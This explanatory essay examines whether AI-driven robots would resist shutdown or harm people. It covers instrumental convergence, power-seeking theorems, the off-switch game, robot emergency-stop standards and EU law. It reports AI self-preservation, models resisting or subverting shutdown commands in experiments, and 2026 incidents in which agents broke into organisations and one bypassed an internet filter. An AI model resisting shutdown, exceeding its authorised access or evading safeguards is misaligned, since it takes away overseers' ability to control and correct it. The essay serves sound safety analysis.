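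A robot might also protect itself because it usually has to be working to achieve its goals, whatever they are. Self-protection would then be an instrumental goal, meaning one that an agent pursues because it helps with its other aims. This requires neither evolution nor a built-in drive. Modern forecasts of doom rely mostly on this argument.

### The chess robot and the coffee robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its best-known form in a paper on "basic AI drives" (Omohundro 2008). He argued that, without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

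*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) fills in the steps. The robot has a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome, and the score depends only on how many games it wins against good players. If someone unplugs it, it wins no more games, so it has a reason to prevent that. If it believes that a roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently, and nothing in its utility function counts against murder. Omohundro wrote in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that his nine-year-old nephew easily followed the logic, while adults at his lectures had stood up, red in the face, to object.

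Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the same argument about a robot that fetches coffee. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes his line "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", which comes from a 2019 book. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces an online argument in which he described a simplified version. The robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said that the robot's best strategy always includes pressing the button, however unlikely the human is to switch it off.

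Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the human has a 1 percent chance of switching off the robot. The robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button, so it presses. It would do the same if the risk were one in a million. But if the designers subtract 0.05 from the reward whenever the robot harms the human, pressing the button is worth 0.95, and the robot presses it only if the risk of shutdown is above 5 percent. Russell's result is correct for his example, but it depends on the robot caring only about coffee.

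To get from these examples to a forecast of robot violence, someone has to accept four premises:

1. Capable robots will have aims.
2. Staying in operation serves most aims.
3. People threaten to stop robots from operating.
4. Violence is the robots' best response to that threat.

### Whether capable robots would have aims

In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), Brooks denied that anyone was close to building a machine with intentions. Machine learning could teach a computer to recognise a picture of a cat, he observed, but gave it no goals or wants. He thought the Roomba perhaps had more volition than any other robot. It circles over a dirty patch until it no longer detects dirt rattling in its suction system, yet it doesn't know that humans exist and treats a person as another obstacle. Baxter, a factory robot from his company Rethink Robotics, stopped when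 it bumped into someone, but it didn't know that the person in its way was the same kind of thing as the person who trained it. Brooks said that a malevolent machine would need intentions of its own and a deep understanding of people, and that nobody should worry about one for the next few hundred years.

This was a fair description of robots in 2014, but Brooks's timetable already looks far too slow for software. Agents built on language models now pursue goals through many steps and can describe human motives in detail. Some may still doubt that these agents have intentions in Brooks's sense, but the instrumental argument doesn't require intentions. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it, regardless of how its makers built it. Customers will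 want robots that do this because they buy robots to get things done.

Omohundro also thought that capable machines would come to pursue their goals more consistently. He gave the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who could therefore travel in circles for ever, wasting money on each trip. According to a theorem in economics, an agent can avoid such traps only by acting as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Omohundro expected self-improving machines to remove these inconsistencies. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that artificial agents may not fit this model. People get by with inconsistent preferences, and a robot could waste a little in the same way and still be useful.

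Some of the best-known sceptics accept that machines can have goals but deny that intelligence brings any wish to dominate. The psychologist Steven Pinker says that stories of AI catastrophe "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". In his view, human tyrants are products of natural selection in one species of primate. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador similarly argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019) that artificial intelligence never had to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate others. Chris Malcolm, in *Why robots won't rule the world*, calls the arguments for a robot takeover silly and is surprised that so many well-educated people take them seriously.

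These replies work well against HAL and against Harari's appeal to evolution. They don't answer Omohundro or Russell, whose robots have no wish to dominate anyone. Russell insisted that his coffee robot had no hatred, no desire for power and no built-in survival instinct. Pinker's own definition of intelligence supports part of the case against him. *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes him defining it as the ability to find new means to a goal, and staying switched on is one of the means a robot needs to complete an errand.

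### Whether staying switched on serves most aims

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that agents with very different final goals will find many of the same means useful. His list of these means includes preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring more resources.

According to the copy of the exchange on the French website Parlons Futur, LeCun replied to the coffee example that the robot's instinct for self-preservation disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and you can then turn it off. This is a good reply for errands that end, but it doesn't apply to a chess robot that is supposed to win as many games as possible, and even the coffee robot has a reason to resist being turned off on the way to the café. LeCun's point does suggest that giving robots small jobs that finish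 would make them safer.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned the general idea into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They took an environment, considered different ways of assigning rewards to its states, and asked which actions would be best under most of them.

For example, suppose a robot must choose between two doors. One leads to permanent shutdown. The other leads to a room from which the robot can reach any of three end states and stay there. Each of the four end states, including shutdown, has a reward drawn at random from the same range. The robot cares only about its long-run average reward, so it heads for the end state with the highest reward. All four are equally likely to have it, so avoiding shutdown is best in three cases out of four. If the second door led to 99 end states, avoiding shutdown would be best in 99 cases out of 100.

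The full theorem doesn't depend on random draws. Any four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, and one of the other end states gets it in the remaining 18. More generally, if the options behind one door include a copy of all the options behind another, at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour the first door as favour the second.

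Turner and his co-authors call this "power-seeking" because they define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it, roughly, as the best reward an agent can reach from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2 and the room with three exits has a power of 3/4.

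The paper's example is the video game Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a single "game over" state, while a living player can reach thousands of other states. Most ways of assigning rewards therefore favour staying alive, even though very few of them resemble the game's real scoring system.

The result also depends on the agent caring about later rewards. An agent that cared only about its next reward would compare just two states, shutdown and the room, and would be equally likely to prefer either. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they proved the theorem only for agents that behave optimally in a finite environment they can fully observe. Real machines rarely meet these conditions. The researchers expected the main conclusions to hold more widely, but they hadn't shown it.

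### Random aims and trained aims

The number of states behind each door depends partly on how someone defines the states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large group of harmless states where the agent does something like counting sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland had five states in the two-door example, random rewards would favour entering it in five cases out of eight. Perhaps designers could then make robots safe by building a Dreamland, but more plausibly a sensible robot would see counting sheep for ever as much the same as being off. In that case, we can infer little about the robot's choice from the number of states, which the original argument also relied on.

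The theorem also favours having more options, which isn't always the same as surviving. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are random. She can take a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she plays and survives, she gets the same choice again. Only one plan starts with the safe option, while many start with roulette, such as playing once and stopping, or playing twice and stopping. Random desires therefore make her much more likely to play. Gallow found that random desires favour actions that leave more choices for later, but he found no general bias towards staying alive.

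Both results assume that an agent's desires are random. But a company that trains a robot to fetch coffee is much more likely to get one that wants to fetch coffee than one with randomly chosen desires. Gallow calls this objection fair but sets it aside to see whether Bostrom's conclusion follows even without it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses the randomness to represent our ignorance of what an agent wants, not to describe how engineers produce agents. However, we are not completely ignorant about a machine that we have trained.

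Thorstad illustrates the objection with his own behaviour. Faced with an old lady who wants to cross the street, he could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values helping far above the rest. If someone randomly shuffled the values he places on these four options, a crime would rank first in 18 of the 24 arrangements, as in the two-door case. But he values helping because of his upbringing and ability to learn, so the count doesn't mean that he only narrowly avoids a life of crime. Adding more possible crimes to the list wouldn't make him more likely to commit one.

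A serious reply is that training settles only some of a robot's preferences. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued in 2023 that many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in training, and that an agent with one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites their result. The two-door example shows why this could happen. Suppose training teaches the robot to prefer A to B and C but never offers it the choice of shutdown. Eight of the 24 possible rankings fit what it has learned, and shutdown comes first in only two of those eight. The robot therefore avoids shutdown in three cases out of four, the same odds as before training. If training had also taught it to prefer shutdown to A, the odds of avoiding shutdown would have fallen to zero.

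The dispute therefore depends on how well training carries over to situations it didn't include. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. When it was put in a place with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. He replies that such failures come from very simple systems, and that a language model trained on nearly every area of human knowledge has a much better grasp of what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sound moral reasons.

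A model's answer to a question is only modest evidence of what it would do as an agent midway through a long task, when nobody has asked about ethics. Correcting bad behaviour in training may not eliminate it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that punishing an agent whenever it visibly seeks power might teach it to hide its power-seeking.

Turner later urged caution about applying his theorem to trained systems. *The Veto Variable* reports his argument that trained systems don't try to maximise reward. On this view, rewards during training shape an agent's habits, as praise shapes a child's, without becoming its goal. Experiments are needed to determine whether today's most advanced systems treat shutdown as something to avoid.

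### Whether people would be a threat

A robot has less to lose from being switched off than an animal has from dying. Fisher asks why a robot would fear shutdown if it were confident that someone would start it again. It could also back up its mind and sacrifice its body, knowing the backup was safe. People who try to switch off a robot may be no threat to it if it has good backups and owners it can trust.

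But people often turn off a machine because they want to change it. Omohundro's chess robot would resist an engineer who wanted it to play checkers as well, since it would then play less chess. A backup doesn't help if the engineer never runs it. Gallow's calculations support this part of Bostrom's list. Suppose that Sia will later choose between two prizes, and that a proposed change to her desires would make her choose the first. The change makes no difference if she already prefers that prize, but if she prefers the second, she loses the one she wants. If her desires are chosen at random, she is therefore more likely to refuse the change than accept it, because she can lose from it but can't gain.

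This tendency has exceptions, some of which Omohundro describes himself. A machine that expected to be destroyed might accept a change that preserved some of its goals. One that had run out of money might sell part of its utility function to an advertiser. Machines that could bargain in this way could make people an offer instead of resisting them.

Robots would also have a reason to spare people as long as they depended on human-run mines, chip plants and repair shops, because they could not keep running without them. Fisher thinks the danger is greatest early on, when robots are few and probably aware of their own vulnerability, and he suggests limiting their abilities until they are widespread and accepted. However, early robots would also depend most on people. A robot economy that no longer needed people would have less to lose from a war, but also less reason to fear being shut down.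 The motive for violence would be strongest between these stages, when robots could manage without people but people could still shut them down.

### Whether violence would be the best response

Omohundro moves quickly from the claim that a robot would want to avoid being unplugged to the claim that it would kill to prevent it. A robot could also protect itself by hiding, copying itself, persuading its owner, bargaining, or doing its job so well that nobody wants to turn it off. Even a robot with no regard for human life would have to compare the risks. If it had a 10 percent chance of being shut down if it cooperated and a 30 percent chance of being destroyed if it attacked, cooperating would be the better choice. Attacking would become the better choice if the robot grew strong enough to cut the risk of an attack below 10 percent, or if it learned that its owners had definitely decided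 to scrap it. A purely selfish robot would therefore be safe for people only while it was weak or well treated.

But a robot with several aims might pass up power that would serve one of them, because seizing it could conflict with the others. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He distinguishes three claims: that power would be useful to most agents, that they would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to cause a permanent catastrophe for humanity. Arguments for the first are strong, but writers often treat them as if they established the third. Gallow makes the same complaint. He would find a billion dollars useful but doesn't plan to become a billionaire, because he values his time more than the money.

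The theorem doesn't show that power-seeking agents would harm people. Turner and his co-authors conjectured that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they admitted that they didn't yet formally understand when power-seeking agents disempower others. Thorstad adds that an agent could seek power, in their sense, to save whales. Even the bias towards more choices that Gallow describes doesn't clearly favor getting rid of people, because other thinking beings force an agent to make more decisions, so a world without them might offer fewer.

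Omohundro would accept some of this. He compares his chess robot to a "human sociopath fixated on chess", and he gives estimates that sociopaths make up 4 percent of the population but 20 percent of prisoners. Laws and their enforcement usually keep such people from causing harm. He recommends building robots with cooperative goals and surrounding them with similar laws. His argument is a warning about robots whose designers fail to do so. LeCun told Russell that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. He and Omohundro therefore disagree mainly about how likely such a mistake is and how easily engineers could correct it.

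Turner, writing as TurnTrout, discussed that exchange in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*. He often agreed with Russell and thought LeCun and Zador sometimes made good points, but he wrote that "confusion hangs thick in the air".

### Experiments on survival and shutdown

Researchers have begun to test these motives in simulated software agents, which are easier and safer to study than robots. In August 2025 Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami published *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* They put agents run by language models into a simple simulation based on Sugarscape, an older model of artificial societies. Agents used up energy and died when it ran out. They could gather and share resources, reproduce or attack one another, and the researchers didn't program them to survive.

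Agents shared and reproduced when resources were plentiful. Under extreme scarcity, some killed others for their resources, and attack rates in the strongest models rose above 80 percent. In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a zone of deadly poison. Many gave up to avoid dying, and the share that obeyed fell from 100 to 33 percent.

Masumori and Ikegami suggested that the models had picked up survival habits from the text used to train them. If so, a will to survive can come from imitation as well as from evolution, design and instrumental reasoning. This explanation fits the treasure test fairly well, because an agent that abandons its task to save itself hasn't served the goal it was given.

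The high attack rate is much weaker evidence of how robots would treat people. The victims were other simulated agents, attacking was one of a few available moves, and the "deaths" happened in something very like a game. Language models are trained on many stories about starving people who fight over food, and they may have been imitating those stories. That would be only partly reassuring, since a robot that imitated them with real weapons would still do damage. But the experiment can't show how often a model would behave this way outside a game, or whether it would attack a human being.

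Several advanced AI models have also sometimes resisted or subverted shutdown commands in controlled experiments, even after explicit instructions to allow shutdown, according to a news summary reproduced in *AI Shows Evidence Of Self-Preservation Behavior* (Clarke, 2025). Researchers disagree about the reason. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that conflicting instructions, to finish a task and to allow shutdown, had confused the models. When the two researchers stated clearly that shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared. Palisade Research, which ran the best-known tests, replied that clearer instructions reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it in every model.

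The two explanations are hard to separate. A model that ignores a shutdown command so that it can finish its work is behaving like Russell's coffee robot, whether or not it has misunderstood its orders. Resistance after the task was over would be better evidence of a wish to survive for its own sake, because the motive should be gone by then, according to LeCun's reply.

Software agents can also do harm without any apparent motive to survive. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring system worked, rather than to steal the answers.

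That explanation doesn't involve fear of shutdown. The agents' behaviour still fits the broader instrumental argument, because knowing how the scorer works would help with almost any task it marks. The agents attacked computers, not people, so METR's finding is only weak evidence about physical violence. But it weakens the idea that a machine with no survival instinct will leave people alone. A robot that pursued a good score just as hard could injure someone in its way, even if it didn't care about being switched off afterwards.

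## Whether people could still stop the machines

A robot with a reason to attack people would be much less dangerous if people could always stop it. Four kinds of safeguard might make that possible, but they fail for different reasons.

- A fail-safe puts a machine into a harmless state when something goes wrong, even if nobody notices. On a train, for example, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst hose stops the train.
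- An off switch lets a person stop the machine. Somebody has to notice the danger, reach the switch and be willing to use it.
- Built-in rules of conduct limit what the machine does while it is running. They work only if designers can put them in a form that the machine will follow as intended.
- Relinquishment, Joy's proposal, means never building the machine. It fails if anyone who could build it goes ahead anyway.

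### Cutting the power

Cutting the power is usually enough to make a factory robot arm safe. According to the manual for ABB's *IRB 2600*, one such arm, an emergency stop overrides every other control, cuts power to the motors and lasts until somebody resets it by hand. Universal Robots' *Glossary* defines three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once, and every joint brakes as fast as it can. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the robot has come to a controlled halt, then cuts it. A category 2 stop also brings the robot to a controlled halt but leaves the power on. All three leave the arm, which is bolted to the floor, motionless.

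A walking robot stays upright only by constantly correcting its balance. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report for the engineering society IEEE, explains that a humanoid can topple even with the power off and every joint locked if it has stopped in an unstable pose. The average humanoid in the report's survey is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg, enough to trap a toddler or an elderly person underneath. Some models now approach 90 kg, according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, although manufacturers said they knew of no one a humanoid had seriously hurt.

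Four-legged robots can have the same problem. Rainbow Robotics warns in *Emergency stop procedures* that the emergency button on its RBQ robot cuts power to all the motors but doesn't lock the legs, so the robot may keep moving on slopes, stairs and slippery floors.

An early version of Agility Robotics' humanoid, Digit, relied on a safety controller outside the robot and fell over if the two lost contact, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. Agility then put a separate safety computer inside the robot, which can step in if the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision. It also added a category 1 stop, which lets Digit come to rest before the power goes off. The German company Neura Robotics told Mint that its 80 kg humanoid tries to regain its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. Other manufacturers avoid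 the problem of falling by using wheels.

A category 1 stop is a less dependable fail-safe than a train's brakes, because it needs power, sensors and balance software to keep working for a moment after something has gone wrong, and one of those may be what has failed. But the risk of a fall matters little to the doom forecast. A robot that collapses when somebody cuts its power may crush the person beside it, but it can't go on to attack anyone else.

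Existing safety standards don't deal well with robots that have to balance. They usually rate a protective system by its probability of dangerous failure per hour, which makes sense for a brake or a sensor. Prather and Keller point out that a humanoid can lose its balance even when no part has failed, so they recommend also testing whether its intended behaviour is safe enough, as engineers do for self-driving cars. They found only one safety standard that didn't exclude legged robots, an American one for industrial mobile robots. It considers tipping only when a load is too heavy or too far from the base. Most standards also forbid a stop from creating new hazards, but a robot may have to swing an arm or take a step to avoid falling as it stops.

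Manufacturers don't yet have an agreed way to stop walking robots safely. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that could become unstable without power. It was still a committee draft in mid-2026, and Mint reported that it was expected to be published by mid-2028. It will cover only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't apply to robots in homes. In September 2026 the Russian article *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026) reported the publication of the first international standard for assessing walking robots, which tests how well they move on stairs, slopes and obstacles.

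### Asimov's laws

Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics are the best-known attempt to write rules of conduct for robots. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law. It must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two. As the futurist Thomas Frey notes in *The Asimov Problem*, Asimov was writing fiction, not policy. The plot of "Runaround" (1942), the story that introduced the laws, depends on them going wrong.

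In the story, two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to repair the equipment that protects them from the Sun. One of them gives the order casually. Speedy was expensive, so its makers have strengthened its Third Law, which makes it protect itself, and there is danger near the selenium pool. The Third Law drives Speedy away when it gets close to the pool and the order draws it back when it is farther out, so it ends up circling at the distance where the two balance. The men will die if Speedy doesn't return, but it doesn't know this, so the First Law has no effect. One of the men walks out into the deadly heat where Speedy can see him, and the robot rescues him.

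A simple formula reproduces the problem. Suppose the order pulls Speedy forward with a strength of 4, and the danger pushes it back with a strength of 20 divided by Speedy's distance from the pool in metres. The two cancel out at 5 metres, so the robot never reaches the pool. An urgent order with a strength of 20 would get it to 1 metre from the pool.

As worded, the laws put obedience above self-protection, so Speedy should have walked straight to the pool. Its makers sensibly weighted the laws instead of ranking them strictly, because a strict ranking would let any careless order destroy an expensive machine. But weights can cancel each other out. The three laws don't specify which method to use, and both methods have serious faults.

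They also leave "harm" undefined. In *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, from the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, the researcher Pappas observes that pouring hot water into a mug is fine but pouring it onto someone's hand is not. A robot has to judge the situation as well as the request. Today's language models understand such distinctions far better than any list of definitions could express them, so engineers may no longer need to define every word, but they still have to make sure that a robot acts on what it understands. The lab's researchers recommend explicit written rules as one of three lines of defence.

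Asimov's First Law could prevent people from shutting a robot down. It forbids a robot to let a person come to harm through inaction, so a robot that believes it is preventing an accident would have to refuse an order to shut down.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses mathematics to study whether a robot should let a mistaken person switch it off. The robot wants whatever is best for the person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

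Suppose the robot estimates a 60 percent chance that its action is worth +10 to the person and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Switching itself off is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person allows the good action and stops the bad one.

Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision at a rate *e*. The person then allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*, which is above zero only if *e* is less than 3/7, or about 43 percent. If the person errs more often than that, the robot should switch itself off. The result changes when the robot is more confident that its action is good.

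| Robot's belief that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | When waiting is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14*e* | Error rate below 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11*e* | Error rate below 18% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10*e* | Never better than acting |

A robot that is certain its action is good gains nothing by waiting for a person to decide whether to switch it off, even if that person never makes mistakes. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the robot has a reason to disable its off switch. This is true even when the robot's certainty is misplaced.

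Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general result. If the person always chooses correctly, the robot never does worse by waiting, and it does strictly better if it thinks the action might be either good or bad. This is because the person's decision provides useful information about the action, unlike a shutdown caused by a lightning strike. If the person in the first example decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth −1, halfway between the values of acting and switching off.

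The researchers also worked out a version in which the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is then

Δ = σ²*R* − |μ|*P*

where *R* measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the action's real value, and *P* is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Greater uncertainty makes waiting more attractive, provided that the person's decisions track what is good for them.

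Sometimes a robot shouldn't let a person switch it off. The researchers' example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult in the car. The car knows that it should drive there safely, and the toddler is a very poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. A robot that is much less sure than it should be is also of little use, and it loses more usefulness as it has more actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the model to a robot that has to learn a person's preferences from what they communicate. If the person is fallible, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about those preferences.

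The game improves on a 2015 approach by Nate Soares and colleagues, who looked for ways to adjust a robot's utility function so that it would accept shutdown. At best, the robot became indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

However, the game assumes the hardest part, that the robot aims to do what is good for the person. Omohundro's chess robot has no such aim. It can't learn how to win more games from an engineer's decision to unplug it, so uncertainty about the engineer's wishes gives it no reason to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources and then decide for itself. It would need the person's judgement less as it learned more, which is safe only if it has learned the right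 things.

### When people depend on the machines

Even a machine that never resists may be impossible to turn off if people have drifted into depending on it, as Kaczynski argued in the passage that Joy quotes. Electricity grids are a good test because people already depend on them heavily. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their power. Trains stopped, card payments failed and hospitals switched to generators. Engineers restored most of the supply by the next morning, using connections to neighbouring countries and hydroelectric plants that can start without outside power. Kaczynski's claim is roughly right about an entire grid, because both countries survived a near-total shutdown for less than a day, but a month without power would have been a catastrophe.

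But people seldom need to switch off an entire grid. During a winter storm in February 2021, Texas operators cut power to millions of customers to keep the whole grid from collapsing. Texas officials attributed 246 deaths to the storm, many of them from cold, so even a partial shutdown can be deadly. Operators also plan for the sudden loss of a large power station, so they can disconnect any one station for repair. Kaczynski's conclusion holds only for a machine that nothing else can replace, and people who depend on electricity can get it from many different machines.

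Many systems could fail at once if every company used the same software. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks in many countries at once. Having many power stations would be much less of a safeguard if one AI system ran most of them.

Payment systems show how a fallback can disappear. If the card network fails, shops can take cash, as long as their customers carry some. Each customer who stops carrying cash makes a sensible choice, and eventually shops stop accepting it, though nobody decided to abolish it. Kaczynski describes the same kind of drift. Governments can resist it by paying to maintain alternatives or, as in Sweden, by advising households to keep some cash at home.

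Dependence also changes when it makes sense to use an off switch. Suppose a control system has a 1 percent chance of causing damage worth 1,000, an expected loss of 10. If shutting it down would lose people 5, they should do it. If they later rely on it so much that a shutdown would lose them 50, they will leave it running, although it is no safer than before. They would now shut it down only if the chance of disaster rose above 5 percent. Kaczynski's drift could therefore lead to disaster well before people become completely unable to switch the machines off, because they would accept more risk as they grew more dependent.

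### What European law requires

The European Union already requires most machines to have an emergency stop, which must halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. A humanoid robot that falls on somebody when its power goes off may break the rule against additional risks. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which is due to replace the present machinery directive from 20 January 2027, keeps the emergency stop requirement and adds a "supervisory function" for autonomous mobile machines. This function must let a human supervisor receive information from the machine remotely. According to Computer&Automation's *Forced to act*, the supervisor must also be able to stop and restart the machine safely or move it to a safe position.

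Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which also covers software, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, ignore or reverse their output, and bring them to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. In terms of the off-switch game, this rule is meant to keep *e* low.

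Most of these duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

Robots may be largely exempt from Article 14. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that under the provisional deal in May 2026, AI in machinery would not have to meet both the AI Act and the machinery rules, and A&O Shearman says the final text kept the deal's main compromises. The duty to make a robot stoppable would then come mainly from the machinery rules. Article 14 will still matter for critical infrastructure, such as AI safety systems in electricity supply. But a stop button on software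 that runs a grid is of little use unless the operator still has people who can run the grid without the software.

### Relinquishment and Kurzweil's replies

If relinquishment worked, nobody would build dangerous machines, so nobody would need to stop them. Joy knew it would be hard to enforce. He thought inspectors would have to check laboratories and computer networks on an unprecedented scale, with some loss of privacy and trade secrecy, and that scientists would need an ethical code and the courage to report violations. The international conventions that banned biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993 encouraged him. But the first is a poor precedent, because the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme.

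In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed with Joy about the dangers and said he often defended Joy against people who thought the technologies were impossible. But he objected to giving up whole fields such as nanotechnology. He argued that this would deny treatments to people with cancer, be economic suicide for any country that tried it, and drive research underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on it.

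His point about underground research is strong for work a small laboratory can do, such as altering a virus. It is weaker for large numbers of robots or the most advanced AI models, which need chip plants and data centres that are very hard to hide.

Kurzweil took comfort from computer viruses, which are also self-replicating. People had feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but defences improved along with them, and he put the damage at well under a tenth of one percent of the benefit from the networks. He expected people to defend themselves much more vigorously against replicators that could kill. But even a vigorous defence can come too late. Companies usually write one after a virus has infected some computers, and owners can then wipe those computers and restore their files, but nobody can restore people who have died. Low average damage is also weak evidence about the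 worst case, which was Joy's main concern.

Kurzweil wanted "fine-grained" relinquishment rather than giving up whole fields. He endorsed a Foresight Institute guideline that nanotechnologists should not develop machines able to copy themselves in a natural environment. Following it would prevent many accidents while giving up little. But researchers who followed it would still produce most of the knowledge that someone else would need to build such machines. Kurzweil also quoted Kaczynski's claim that nobody can remove the bad parts of technology and keep the good ones, and agreed that benefits and risks are deeply entangled. If they are, a narrow ban may be hard to define.

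Kurzweil's most specific proposal was to use Ralph Merkle's "Broadcast Architecture", in which replicators don't store the instructions for copying themselves. They have to fetch them from a secure central server, so the operators can stop replication by switching off the server. This is a fail-safe against grey goo that escapes by accident, because a machine that loses contact with the server can't reproduce. It wouldn't stop an attacker from building replicators with the instructions inside. The server would also be an obvious target, since anyone who seized it could tell every machine what to build. Intelligent robots might save the instructions or work them out for themselves, which the robots in *R.U.R.* could not do.

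### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own work. The attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July. OpenAI determined on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), and moved to contain them. OpenAI could have switched the agents off sooner, but for about a week it didn't know that it needed to.

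OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). The company kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests, some as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

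OpenAI stopped again in September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reported that an agent in training had got around a filter on its internet access on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that training run and said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models, and their use with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

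These pauses are good evidence that developers can stop, because they paused even though it lost them valuable time in a very competitive industry. But the main pauses followed break-ins or other breaches, when the controls that should have contained the agents had already failed. A company can improve its controls after a break-in, but it might not get that chance after a worse accident. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example of stopping in time. Internal tests had shown that the model didn't reliably keep to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

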